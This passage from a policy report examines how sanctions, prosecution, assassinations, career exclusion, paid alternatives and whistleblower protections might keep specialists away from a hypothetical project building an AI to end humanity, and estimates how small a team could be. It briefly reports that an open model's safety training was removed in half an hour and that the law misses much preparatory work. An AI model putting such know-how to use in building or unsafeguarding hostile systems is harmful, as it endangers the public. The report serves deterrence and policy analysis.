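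Evidence on whether sanctions kept scientists in Iran is mixed. Mansouri said that by the end of 2018 emigration had been rising for more than a decade, a period that included some of the harshest sanctions. More scientists came back to work in Iran after the 2015 agreement, so greater openness brought some people home as well as letting others leave. But after the United States restored its sanctions and the currency collapsed, more students applied to other countries or stayed at home because they could no longer afford to apply in the United States. All these accounts are based on scientists' impressions, and they don't show how many of those who stayed went into weapons work.

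### American chip engineers in China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred a much larger group of specialists, all "US persons", from supporting the production of advanced computer chips in China without a licence. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as anyone in the United States. An American engineer at a Chinese company could break the rule even if all her equipment came from Japan. Wilful violations of US export law carry up to 20 years in prison.

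The rule took effect on 12 October, five days after its publication, and companies complied almost at once. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. American suppliers withdrew engineers from YMTC, a Chinese memory chip maker. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that YMTC had asked American employees in core technical jobs to leave.

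Nobody has published a reliable count of how many engineers left. The Wall Street Journal found at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 Chinese chip companies in October 2022, but it was counting executives who might have been affected, not resignations. Social media claims that every American in the Chinese industry had quit overnight were exaggerated. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, stayed in his post, and the company's later filings gave his nationality as Chinese instead of American.

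It is also unclear how well the companies replaced those who left. Chinese chipmaking continued, and in August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Chinese companies could train their own people or hire from Taiwan and South Korea, where the rule did not apply to most engineers. But the United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines at the same time, so production figures cannot isolate the effect of losing American staff.

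The chip rule probably affected specialists faster than the SPND sanctions did because many of them had homes, savings or relatives in the United States and could expect the authorities to find out where they worked. Their employers also feared losing access to American technology and enforced the rule themselves. An apocalyptic AI project would hide its staff instead of sending them home, but a similar rule could still discourage engineers at legitimate cloud companies or contractors from serving the project, if someone recognised what the customer was.

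### Killings of Iranian scientists

Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four scientists with links to Iran's nuclear programme. Iran blamed Israel, which did not publicly accept responsibility. A fifth scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb in November 2010 and became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation a few months later. Fakhrizadeh died in an ambush near Tehran in November 2020.

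During its war with Iran in June 2025, Israel killed scientists openly. Its armed forces named 11 of them, including Abbasi. Press reports put the total at almost 20, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (2025), and the attacks also killed many of the scientists' relatives. The institute could find no public evidence that eight scientists who were not on Israel's list had a link to SPND or the old weapons programme.

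No reliable evidence shows how the killings affected recruitment. In 2012 the journalist Ronen Bergman reported an Israeli claim that frightened scientists were asking to move to civilian projects. If true, this would be deterrence by punishment, but the claim came from people with an interest in showing that the campaign worked. Abbasi did not withdraw. The dead Israel named in 2025 also included Borji and at least two other men the United States had sanctioned in 2019. Any fear Iranian scientists felt after 2019 might therefore have come from the sanctions, the assassinations or both, and nobody can separate the effects.

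Most assessments deal with the loss of knowledge instead. Officials quoted in *Sneak Bombings, Murdering Scientists Delay but Not Stop Nuke Development* doubted that killing scientists would seriously damage Iran's nuclear expertise, though it might slow work for a while. Experts told WWBL, an American local news site, that Iran could replace the people but would find the lost expertise harder to rebuild. Vilches Arguello (2026), in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, reports a more favourable assessment of the strikes, including those of 2026. That assessment covers wrecked buildings and equipment as well as dead scientists, so it doesn't show what the killings alone achieved.

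The legal objections to these killings are serious. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat, and research that might contribute to a bomb years later does not meet that test. In war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the International Committee of the Red Cross generally does not count designing weapons as doing so. Defenders of the killings reply that a nuclear bomb could threaten Israel's existence and that senior weapons scientists are closer to military commanders than to ordinary civilians. This reply is weakest for scientists with no known weapons role, and it does not justify disregard for their families.

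Even if the killings work, there is a moral objection to imposing death without trial on people for what others may later do with their knowledge. Rahighi, by contrast, was able to dispute the accusation against him. The Arms Control Association's *Averting a Nuclear Crisis with Iran Post-Snapback* urges the United States to oppose further targeting of scientists and warns that more strikes could push Iran closer to building nuclear weapons. Nothing in this record justifies violence against AI researchers.

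### Criminal law on expert help

An AI specialist who knowingly helped plan mass murder could already face a long prison sentence. In the United States, prosecutors could choose from several offences.

| Offence | What the specialist must know or intend | Usual maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Material support for a terrorist crime | That the help is for one of a list of crimes, such as a biological attack | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
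| Material support for a listed foreign terrorist organisation | That the organisation is on the list or engages in terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies |
| Developing a biological weapon, or helping an organisation to do so | That the agent is meant for use as a weapon | Life |
| General conspiracy | That the agreed plan involves a federal crime | 5 years |

Material support includes "expert advice or assistance", which the law defines as help derived from scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge. Fine-tuning a model to design a pathogen for a planned attack would qualify. Under the first offence, a hired expert who knew about the attack could be guilty even if she did not want it to happen. Her belief that the plan would fail would probably not be a defence.

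The second offence is easier to prove because prosecutors don't have to connect the help to a particular attack. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government could apply it even to people who wanted to teach listed groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. But the State Department can list only foreign organisations, so it could not list a project in California. It also has to know about an organisation before it can list it. It listed Aum Shinrikyo in 1997, more than two years after the attack on the Tokyo subway.

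Conspiracy law could reach a project earlier. Prosecutors generally have to show that two or more people agreed to commit a crime and that one of them took a step towards it. The step can be lawful, such as renting chips. It is harder to prove that a hired expert joined the agreement. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the reversal of convictions of merchants who had sold sugar and other supplies to illegal distillers, because knowing what the buyers would do with the goods did not by itself make the sellers part of a conspiracy. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than he could lawfully have needed. By analogy, conspiracy would probably be easier to prove against an engineer who built something with no plausible lawful use than against one who provided ordinary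 computing help.

An unwitting helper commits none of these crimes. But American courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so an engineer who strongly suspected the truth and took steps to avoid confirming it might be convicted even if nobody had told them.

Outside the United States, much depends on national law. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to prohibit private groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and from helping others to do so. It is meant to close the kind of legal gap that benefited Aum's chemists. The resolution places duties on governments, so prosecutors would have to charge a specialist under whatever law her country had passed. It would cover a specialist who used a model to develop a nerve agent, but because it does not treat AI itself as a weapon, it might not cover training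 a hostile AI system to act by itself.

Before there is a plot, much of an apocalyptic AI project's work would break none of these laws. A person may believe that humanity should die out and say so in public. In the United States, advocacy becomes a crime only in narrow circumstances, such as when a speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. None of the offences in the table forbids downloading an open-weight model, removing its safety training, connecting it to other software or hiring people to improve its long-term planning. This work usually becomes a crime because of its purpose, which the leader can hide.

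Some countries allow the police to act sooner. In Britain, anyone who intends to commit or assist terrorism breaks the law by doing anything to prepare for it, even alone. But the prosecutor still has to prove the intention. For an AI project, the best evidence might be messages in which the leader explains the aim to a specialist, but a careful leader would send very few.

### A ban on the research itself

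If a law banned certain research, prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone meant to do with the results. Scher and colleagues propose such a ban in their draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, which no government has adopted. Article VIII would restrict research that could bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to enforce, such as work on more efficient training methods, ways of training large models on scattered or consumer-grade hardware, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to ban and which to permit under supervision.

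Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, each country would make an agency responsible for staying in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, telling them what was off limits and punishing violations. The draft calls for penalties that are proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter, but it sets no specific sentences and leaves each country to pass the necessary laws. Researchers who stumbled on a forbidden advance could report it through a secure channel. International inspectors might interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track where they were employed, or be stationed inside organisations that could be hiding such work. The draft also protects whistleblowers.

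A ban on specific training methods would mainly affect an apocalyptic project's hired experts and unwitting helpers. An engineer asked to develop a banned method would know that the work was illegal, even if the leader told her it was for customer service. She could refuse or report it without guessing his motives. Contact with the national agency might also make the risk of discovery seem more real to her than reading the statute would. A believer with the same job would gain nothing from hiding the project's aim, because the method would be evidence against him.

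The boundary of the ban is difficult to draw, however. Engineers routinely make models more efficient to save money or run them on a phone, and a technique from medical imaging might also speed up the training of much larger systems. If researchers can't tell what the ban covers, cautious ones will avoid anything close to it and reckless ones will argue that it never applied to them. The international body could help by publishing examples and answering questions in advance. But a secret project would learn from very precise guidance which ideas were most useful, and the body would have to revise the guidance constantly as the field changed.

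Many scientists would also object to any government deciding which ideas they may explore. US law set a precedent by treating certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government used this law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article, based largely on public sources, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after about six months, when similar information appeared elsewhere, so the courts never reached a final decision on whether the law was compatible with freedom of the press. AI research would be harder to control than bomb designs, because companies and universities around the world use the same methods for ordinary products.

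Supporters of the treaty can reply that a risk of human extinction justifies limits that would be intolerable in most sciences. Even someone who accepts that might worry about inspectors keeping track of where former researchers work. This could identify people a secret project had hired, but it would also put many innocent people on a list of possible suspects, and Rahighi's experience suggests that it can be hard to get off such a list.

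The research ban would miss some of the people it is meant to stop. A small team fine-tuning an existing open-weight model with published methods would not need to discover anything new. Unless another part of the treaty covered the team's computing or its model, its specialists could do most of their work without researching a banned topic.

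## Career losses and paid alternatives

A profession can end a scientist's career without proving that she committed a crime. Her employer can dismiss her, funders can reject her applications, journals can refuse her papers and colleagues can stop working with her. The profession can therefore punish work that is dangerous but legal, which would include much of an apocalyptic AI project's early work.

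Exclusion from a profession works best when most of its members agree that the work is wrong and can find out who is doing it. The profession must also control something the specialist still wants, such as a university post or the respect of former colleagues. It is hard to find out who works on a secret project, and a believer who has already given up his career, as several of Aum's scientists did, wants little that his profession can offer.

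Like sanctions, exclusion can backfire. It may discourage an engineer from joining a project, but once she has joined, she may have less reason to leave because her old colleagues may not take her back.

### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. He Jiankui set the project's aim but relied on specialists to carry it out. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally.

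| Person | Position | Prison sentence | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| He Jiankui | Led the project from a Shenzhen university | 3 years | 3 million yuan (about $430,000) |
| Zhang Renli | Worked at a medical academy and hospital in Guangdong | 2 years | 1 million yuan |
| Qin Jinzhou | Embryologist at He's university | 18 months, suspended | 500,000 yuan |

The university had dismissed He that January. Chinese authorities also banned all three for life from working in assisted reproduction or applying for public research money. More than 120 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the experiment, and no journal published He's account of it. Scientists in his profession largely agreed that he had done wrong, and they controlled much of what he wanted.

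But it did not stop him in time, although several foreign scientists had known about his plans. The Associated Press reported in 2019 that the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello had learned of the pregnancy months before the births. Mello told He that he disapproved, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies. None of the scientists who knew made the experiment public, and they had no obvious office to report it to.

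After leaving prison in April 2022, He set up a laboratory in Beijing and looked for private donors. Hong Kong gave him a visa in February 2023 and quickly revoked it, but a private university in Wuhan appointed him later that year to run an institute of genetic medicine. By 2025 he was promoting embryo editing as a way to prevent Alzheimer's disease, and he said the authorities were holding his passport. Leading institutions still kept their distance, but support from a less prestigious university and private donors let him continue some of his research. Much less is publicly known about what Zhang and Qin did next.

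Chinese institutions still rely on dismissal. In November 2026 they fired the two leaders of a gene-editing study in which a child had died, and disciplined several others, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). Investigators found that the scientists had not flagged warning signs from primate tests and had left the death out of their paper. The child, a six-year-old girl, died in 2025 after treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). A hospital had approved the treatment. The university did not say it was investigating until July 2026, after an outside report of the death, according to Yang (2026) in *Chinese scientist faces probe after girl dies ‘after experimental gene therapy’*.

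In both cases the profession acted after the scientists had sought recognition. He Jiankui had announced the births, and the others had published a paper. A specialist in an apocalyptic AI project would not announce or publish their work.

Agreement about what is wrong can also be narrower than it looks. Many biologists who condemned He Jiankui accept experiments on human embryos that nobody will implant. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a new experiment on single-celled embryos worried some researchers. Almost all AI researchers would condemn a plan to kill everyone, but they have no similar agreement about the technical work it would need.

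### Charles Lieber's move to Shenzhen

Charles Lieber chaired Harvard's chemistry department and was known for electronic devices small enough to record from individual brain cells. In December 2021 a Boston jury convicted him of lying to US authorities about his links to a Chinese recruitment programme, and of related tax and banking offences. Wuhan University of Technology had agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month and provide more than $1.5 million for a laboratory.

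His legal penalty was light. He spent two days in jail after his arrest, and in April 2023 a judge added six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution. His career suffered more. Harvard put him on leave when he was arrested in January 2020, and he retired in early 2023. In April 2025 he became a professor at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

American institutions had little left to threaten him with, because a wealthy employer abroad wanted his skills and didn't mind the conviction. Many of his peers also didn't think he deserved to be excluded. Before the trial, about 40 scientists, including seven Nobel laureates, had signed an open letter supporting him. His crime was hiding his links to China, and the research was legal.

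The United States lost a leading chemist to a rival, which is a poor result if the purpose was to protect American science. It would matter less if the purpose were to stop an apocalyptic AI project. If a disgraced engineer moves from a laboratory in California to a legitimate one in Shenzhen, the project has still failed to recruit her. The danger is in making her unemployable everywhere else, because the project may then be the only place she can find work.

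### Scientists who had done nothing wrong

Lieber's prosecution was part of the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter economic espionage. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, separately asked universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign ties. According to the magazine *Science*, 103 of the 246 scientists under scrutiny had lost their jobs by 2023. Very few faced criminal charges.

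These investigations also affected people nobody had accused. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) analysed the publications of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. After the NIH investigations began, scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had collaborated with colleagues in other countries. The gap was larger when the team took citations into account, and in fields that had relied more on NIH money. Other tensions between the two countries grew in the same years, so the investigations may not explain the whole gap.

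Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities. About 61% had thought of leaving the country, and 45% of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, but the team also used data on where scientists published and found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China.

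Career threats can therefore change the behaviour of many ordinary scientists even when only a few lose their jobs, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to deter hired experts. But most of those who changed their behaviour had done nothing wrong, and some gave up useful work or emigrated. A campaign against apocalyptic AI projects could do the same damage if employers avoided everyone from a particular country, or everyone who had argued that AI should succeed humanity.

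### The German engineers who left Egypt

The German rocket engineers whose withdrawal from Egypt Dunn attributed to bombings also had job offers at home.

Most of the rocket specialists came from a jet-propulsion institute in Stuttgart. They felt underemployed in West Germany and offered their services to Egypt in 1959, according to *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract in The Jerusalem Post from Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations. Egypt gave them luxurious housing and huge salaries. Riegler (2014) adds in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* that the institute had too many funders and an unclear division of responsibilities, which made Egypt look like a way out. Most were hired experts, but *Der Spiegel* reported in 1963 that a minority of the Germans in Egypt saw its president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, as continuing Hitler's fight against the Jews.

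The first serious pressure came in 1961, when the West German transport minister, whose ministry subsidised the institute, demanded that it dismiss every member involved in the Egyptian work. The institute's founder, Eugen Sänger, gave up his role in Cairo and in 1963 obtained a new chair in Berlin. His colleagues moved to Cairo for good and worked under another rocket expert, Wolfgang Pilz. Sänger, who was famous and had good prospects at home, left the project under the threat of dismissal, but the same threat tied his colleagues more closely to Egypt.

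Israel's intelligence agency, the Mossad, began a much more violent campaign in 1962. Its agents abducted Heinz Krug, who bought parts for the rocket team from an office in Munich. In Bergman's account, they interrogated him in Israel for months and then shot him. But according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles*, a former SS officer working for the Mossad killed him near Munich. A parcel bomb meant for Pilz injured his secretary, and another killed five Egyptian workers. In early 1963, Swiss police arrested two men for threatening the daughter of Paul Goercke, a guidance expert. Israel's prime minister soon ended the campaign.

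Riegler reports that at a meeting that March, a senior West German official said the constitution made a law against working in Egypt unlikely and suggested finding the scientists other jobs. *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay*, a later Jewish Telegraphic Agency article, cites unconfirmed accounts that West Germany and other Western governments were quietly arranging well-paid jobs for them. About 120 workers at an aircraft factory, 60% of its staff, had reportedly given notice.

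The timing suggests that fear was not the main reason for leaving. At least 80 Germans went home within five months, according to the agency's *German Scientists Reported Leaving Cairo; Worked on Rockets*. The report mentions a dispute over West Germany's decision to establish diplomatic relations with Israel, so it must date from about 1965, some two years after the worst attacks. It lists the reasons for leaving as low morale, Egypt's shortage of foreign currency for salaries, and money from the German government and industry. In another of the agency's reports, *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*, Pilz gave the attacks as a reason not to return, saying that West Germany could not guarantee his safety.

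Fear may still have made the offers more attractive. Bergman writes that nearly all the scientists accepted jobs in Germany, perhaps because they feared for their lives. The agency's *Five German Rocket Experts Leave Egypt; 500 Still at Work There* reports that the Germans still in Cairo denied that money had lured anyone away. They said that the 30 or so aircraft workers who had left were at the end of their contracts and that two people were applying for each vacancy. But they had an interest in making the programme look healthy.

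*Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oren, 2022) describes a recently released internal history of the Mossad's campaign against Egypt's missile program, which the agency wrote in 1982. The history covers intimidation, killings and job offers, and its authors doubt that the whole effort was worthwhile. Oren calls the campaign's role in the failure of Egypt's missiles "far from clear". The guidance systems had never worked well, and Egypt was short of money.

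Job offers and Egypt's money troubles probably mattered at least as much as the bombs, and the offers did not involve killing anyone. The offers came when the engineers had reason to consider them, because contracts were ending and the work was going badly. Pilz eventually refused to renew his contract and left secretly, according to the agency's *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts; Seeks to Replace Them*. Deterrence by denial may therefore have helped too.

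### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay at home

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 left thousands of weapons scientists with tiny salaries or none. In March 1992, Igor Domaradskij, a former director at a Soviet biological weapons centre, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow because he was desperate for work. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, takes this account from his memoir and adds that he made a similar offer to the president of a Russian republic, who apparently did not reply.

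Western governments responded by trying to give such scientists better alternatives. Under an agreement signed in 1992, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, foreign governments chose which to fund, and the centre paid the scientists directly so that their institutes could not divert the money. The centre had about 170 staff and supported people at more than 700 institutes, according to Hollon's *From Russia, with Labs*.

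In its first 17 years, the centre spent more than $850 million on over 2,700 projects, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. That is about $50 million a year, or a little over $300,000 a project. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw, and the centre later moved to Kazakhstan.

Its funders could count projects but couldn't easily tell how many scientists would otherwise have gone to work for Iran or North Korea. Ball and Gerber complained in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (PONARS Eurasia) that they had seen no evidence that such programmes worked. They set out to collect some and reported the results in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005).

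They surveyed more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes in 2002 and 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball, gives the main findings:

- 21% of the scientists would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field.
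- 12% of those with Western grants would consider it, compared with 25% of those without.
- Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those who had only Russian grants.
- Experience of weapons research made no difference, but older scientists, women and people living near Moscow were less willing.

The survey cannot show that the grants caused the difference, although Ball concluded that "the programs work". Scientists who won Western grants may already have had better prospects or warmer feelings towards the West. Unsuccessful applicants alone would have made a fairer comparison group, but the 25% figure combines them with people who had never applied. The programme being evaluated also paid for the survey. Russia's nuclear ministry kept the researchers out of its institutes, so the sample missed many of the people who knew most about building a bomb.

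Scientists who say they would consider a job also may not take it. A scientist can express frustration to an interviewer without consequence, whereas moving to North Korea means uprooting a family and perhaps never working in the West again. Others may have hidden their willingness, since most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad. The question also concerned government jobs that might involve weapons, so the answers are very weak evidence of how many scientists would help a private group trying to kill everyone.

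A simpler programme provides better evidence of cause and effect. In 1993 the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary at the time, to each of more than 26,000 former Soviet scientists. Anyone with at least three publications in approved journals since 1988 could qualify. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) compared people just above this threshold with people just below it, who were likely to be similar in other ways.

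The grants kept scientists in research, especially outside Moscow, and more than doubled their publications, but reduced emigration only in Moscow. A second grant, for the research teams of the most successful scientists, seems to have made emigrating easier, probably because more publications led to better offers abroad. Each recipient of the first grant got $500, about $13 million in total, so small payments can greatly improve scientists' lives when their other options are terrible. But the recipients were basic researchers, and Ganguli did not measure whether anyone turned down weapons work.

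Scientists who stay in their country can still pass their knowledge abroad. In July 1998 Russia closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on security grounds (Parrish and Robinson 2000). An AI specialist could help a distant project even more easily, by working remotely in the evenings while keeping a salaried job with a respectable employer.

### What AI researchers would give up

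Leading AI researchers have far better outside options than Soviet scientists had in 1992. In 2025, American visa filings showed base salaries of several hundred thousand dollars for technical staff at the main AI companies. The *Wall Street Journal* put OpenAI's average stock-based pay that year at about $1.5 million per employee. Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

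An apocalyptic project with enough money could match ordinary pay packages. Paying ten engineers $1.5 million a year each for two years would cost $30 million, half the earlier estimate for the chips needed to train a leading model. But pay on that scale would attract attention. The project also could not offer much prestige, because its engineers could never publish their results or put the job on a CV.

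The highest salaries go to a small elite, however, and a project might not need any of them if it only had to alter an open-weight model. Many people with enough skill for that earn ordinary software salaries or have no job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. They attributed much of this to AI, although higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may also have played a part. Very few unemployed programmers would knowingly help with mass murder, but one who did not know the project's aim might take the job.

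People who lose jobs at leading AI companies often do well afterwards. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He denied sharing anything sensitive and said he had angered the company by warning its board about poor security. He then founded an investment fund that was managing more than $1 billion the following year. When Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, rivals quickly tried to hire some of the workers.

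AI engineers do not need a licence, so their profession cannot expel them as a medical board can strike off a doctor. In 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern it accused of sabotaging its model training, and sued him for about $1.1 million. A few months later a major AI conference gave a best-paper award to a paper on which he was lead author. The conference judged the paper without regard to its author's conduct, and a profession that judges papers this way has few means of excluding people.

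This weakness also protects dissenters. If AI companies could blacklist anyone they disliked, an engineer who reported a dangerous project might never work in AI again. Companies would best deter recruits by excluding people who knowingly helped such a project and welcoming those who left and reported it.

Governments could also copy the Moscow centre. Scher and colleagues suggest it as a precedent for supporting researchers who lose their jobs because of a ban on advanced AI research. They also mention Project Overcast, under which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. The $50 million a year that supported thousands of Soviet scientists would pay only 100 AI researchers $500,000 each. A cheaper programme might concentrate on people with modest salaries and few job offers, since a small grant improves their options most. It should not require applicants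 to show that they pose a risk, because that would reward anyone who threatened to work for a dangerous group.

### Protection for people who report a project

Someone who reports a dangerous project may lose her job, face a lawsuit or forfeit shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. After public criticism, OpenAI said it would not enforce such terms or take back former employees' shares.

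California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks at companies that train the largest models. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally.

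The law applies to developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. A small apocalyptic project would probably fall below that threshold. A broader California law might still protect its engineers, because it bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a suspected crime to the government.

The European Union's AI Act extended existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, starting in August 2026. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 to protect AI workers nationwide, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

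Rewards for reporting are patchier than protections. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people whose information leads to large penalties for breaking securities law, and the State Department's Rewards for Justice programme can pay for information that prevents international terrorism. Rewards for Justice might cover an apocalyptic project with a foreign connection if officials recognised it as terrorism. Neither scheme pays specifically for reports of dangerous AI development.

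Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go much further. It would protect anyone who, in good faith, gave credible information about treaty violations or other activities that posed a serious risk of human extinction. The protection would cover employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, along with relatives and close associates who are at risk. Governments would have to prevent dismissal, blacklisting, threats, lawsuits and violence against them. Non-disclosure agreements could not stop them from reporting, and countries would offer them asylum and safe travel.

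The draft does not promise whistleblowers money. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of paying them, but warn that governments might see this as bribing citizens to betray their own countries. That objection applies to state projects and is weak when the whistleblower would be reporting a private group planning mass murder. In the earlier example, an engineer already inside a project would go to the police only if her penalty was less than 8. A reward worth 5 to her would raise that limit to 13, so prosecutors could ask for a longer sentence and still persuade her to come forward.

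Ordinary whistleblower law best suits people outside the project, such as a cloud company employee who notices a strange customer and fears her manager's reaction. An engineer inside the project does not want her old job back, but she may need a different job, a promise of leniency for what she has already done, and police protection, as people who left Aum did. Article X offers asylum and forbids criminal action in retaliation for a report, but it does not specify whether she could still be prosecuted for her own part in the project.

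## How many specialists are needed and how many would be willing

Prison, sanctions, career losses and better job offers can each keep some specialists away from an apocalyptic AI project. But the project can replace them unless too few others are left, which depends on how many specialists it needs, how many people have the skills, and how many of those would be willing to help.

### The size of the pool

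Nobody keeps a register of AI specialists, so Scher and colleagues started by counting the people credited on leading models. Six developers had credited 2,708 people in total. To allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little to be counted this way, the team estimated that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff altogether. They think a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to developing leading models. David Luan, who ran an Amazon research lab, said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget.

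The same team estimates that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure of 101,120 for 2025, but that includes online attendance and probably counts people once for each conference they attended. Many attendees are students or academics who have never trained a large model.

Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States and about 523,000 across all 21 countries it lists. The list omits China, which produces more AI papers than any other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. About 4.8 million people have taken one popular online course in machine learning.

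### Why author lists overstate the minimum team

Among Chinese models, the report on DeepSeek-V3 has 199 authors, the one on Qwen3 has 177 and the one on Kimi K2 has 168. American companies credit even more people: 470 for GPT-5, 559 for Llama 3 and 1,135 for Gemini 1.5.

A smaller team could probably do the essential work. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin et al., 2026) lists researchers and engineers together in alphabetical order, so a reader cannot tell who designed the model and who helped for a week. It also includes people who had already left. The list in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li et al., 2026), published three months later, was much longer, with 83 people under the letters A to H compared with 50 in the June list. The work needed to train a model is unlikely to have grown by two-thirds over a summer, so the lists probably reflect how many people the company employs.

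Companies also want products that are cheap to run, pleasant to use and fluent in many languages. A project meant only to build a dangerous system could skip much of that work.

Some reports separate the main contributors from everyone else. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of models for writing software, has 38 authors but names only eight as core contributors.

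Author lists can also omit people. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes the few people who can design and train leading models as the tip of a very large pyramid of workers, including those who maintain data centres. However, a project could rent a data centre or download free software without recruiting the people who built them.

### What small teams have built

Leading AI companies were once fairly small. The Information reported that Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees and that OpenAI had 375 that February, a month before it released GPT-4. Those figures include lawyers, managers and sales staff as well as researchers.

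In January 2026 Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 employees, released a model with 400 billion parameters trained from scratch. TechCrunch reported that Arcee had spent about $20 million over six months and used 2,048 Nvidia chips. Poolside, which trains coding models, has fewer than 70 researchers. According to an interview by Latent Space, a technology podcast, they run roughly 10,000 to 20,000 experiments a month using a largely automated system. Poolside's co-founder, Eiso Kant, described building models as 90% engineering. If he is right, a project might need reliable engineers more than brilliant scientists.

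These companies have not matched the strongest models, which cost far more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or 40,000 times what Arcee spent. That ratio overstates the gap in training costs, because the commitments also pay for serving customers. Even so, a team of 30 would need far more money than Arcee had to train a frontier model.

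Altering an open-weight model takes fewer people. In *s1*, Muennighoff and nine colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one on 1,000 problems with solutions generated by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o1-preview, released a few months earlier, on competition mathematics. In 2024 a single researcher, Dmitrii Volkov, reported removing the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model in half an hour on one chip.

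Outsiders can also retrain much larger models. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes retraining every parameter of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 models on a large cluster of Huawei chips. Such work is common at smaller scales. According to Stanford HAI, people uploaded more than a million models to the sharing platform Hugging Face in 2025, and many were altered versions of existing ones.

These results show that changing a model takes little labour, but not that a small team could make one capable of ending humanity. The s1 team could check its progress against mathematics problems with known answers, but an apocalyptic project would have no such test for its final aim. Like Aum's biologists, it might struggle to work out why an attempt had failed.

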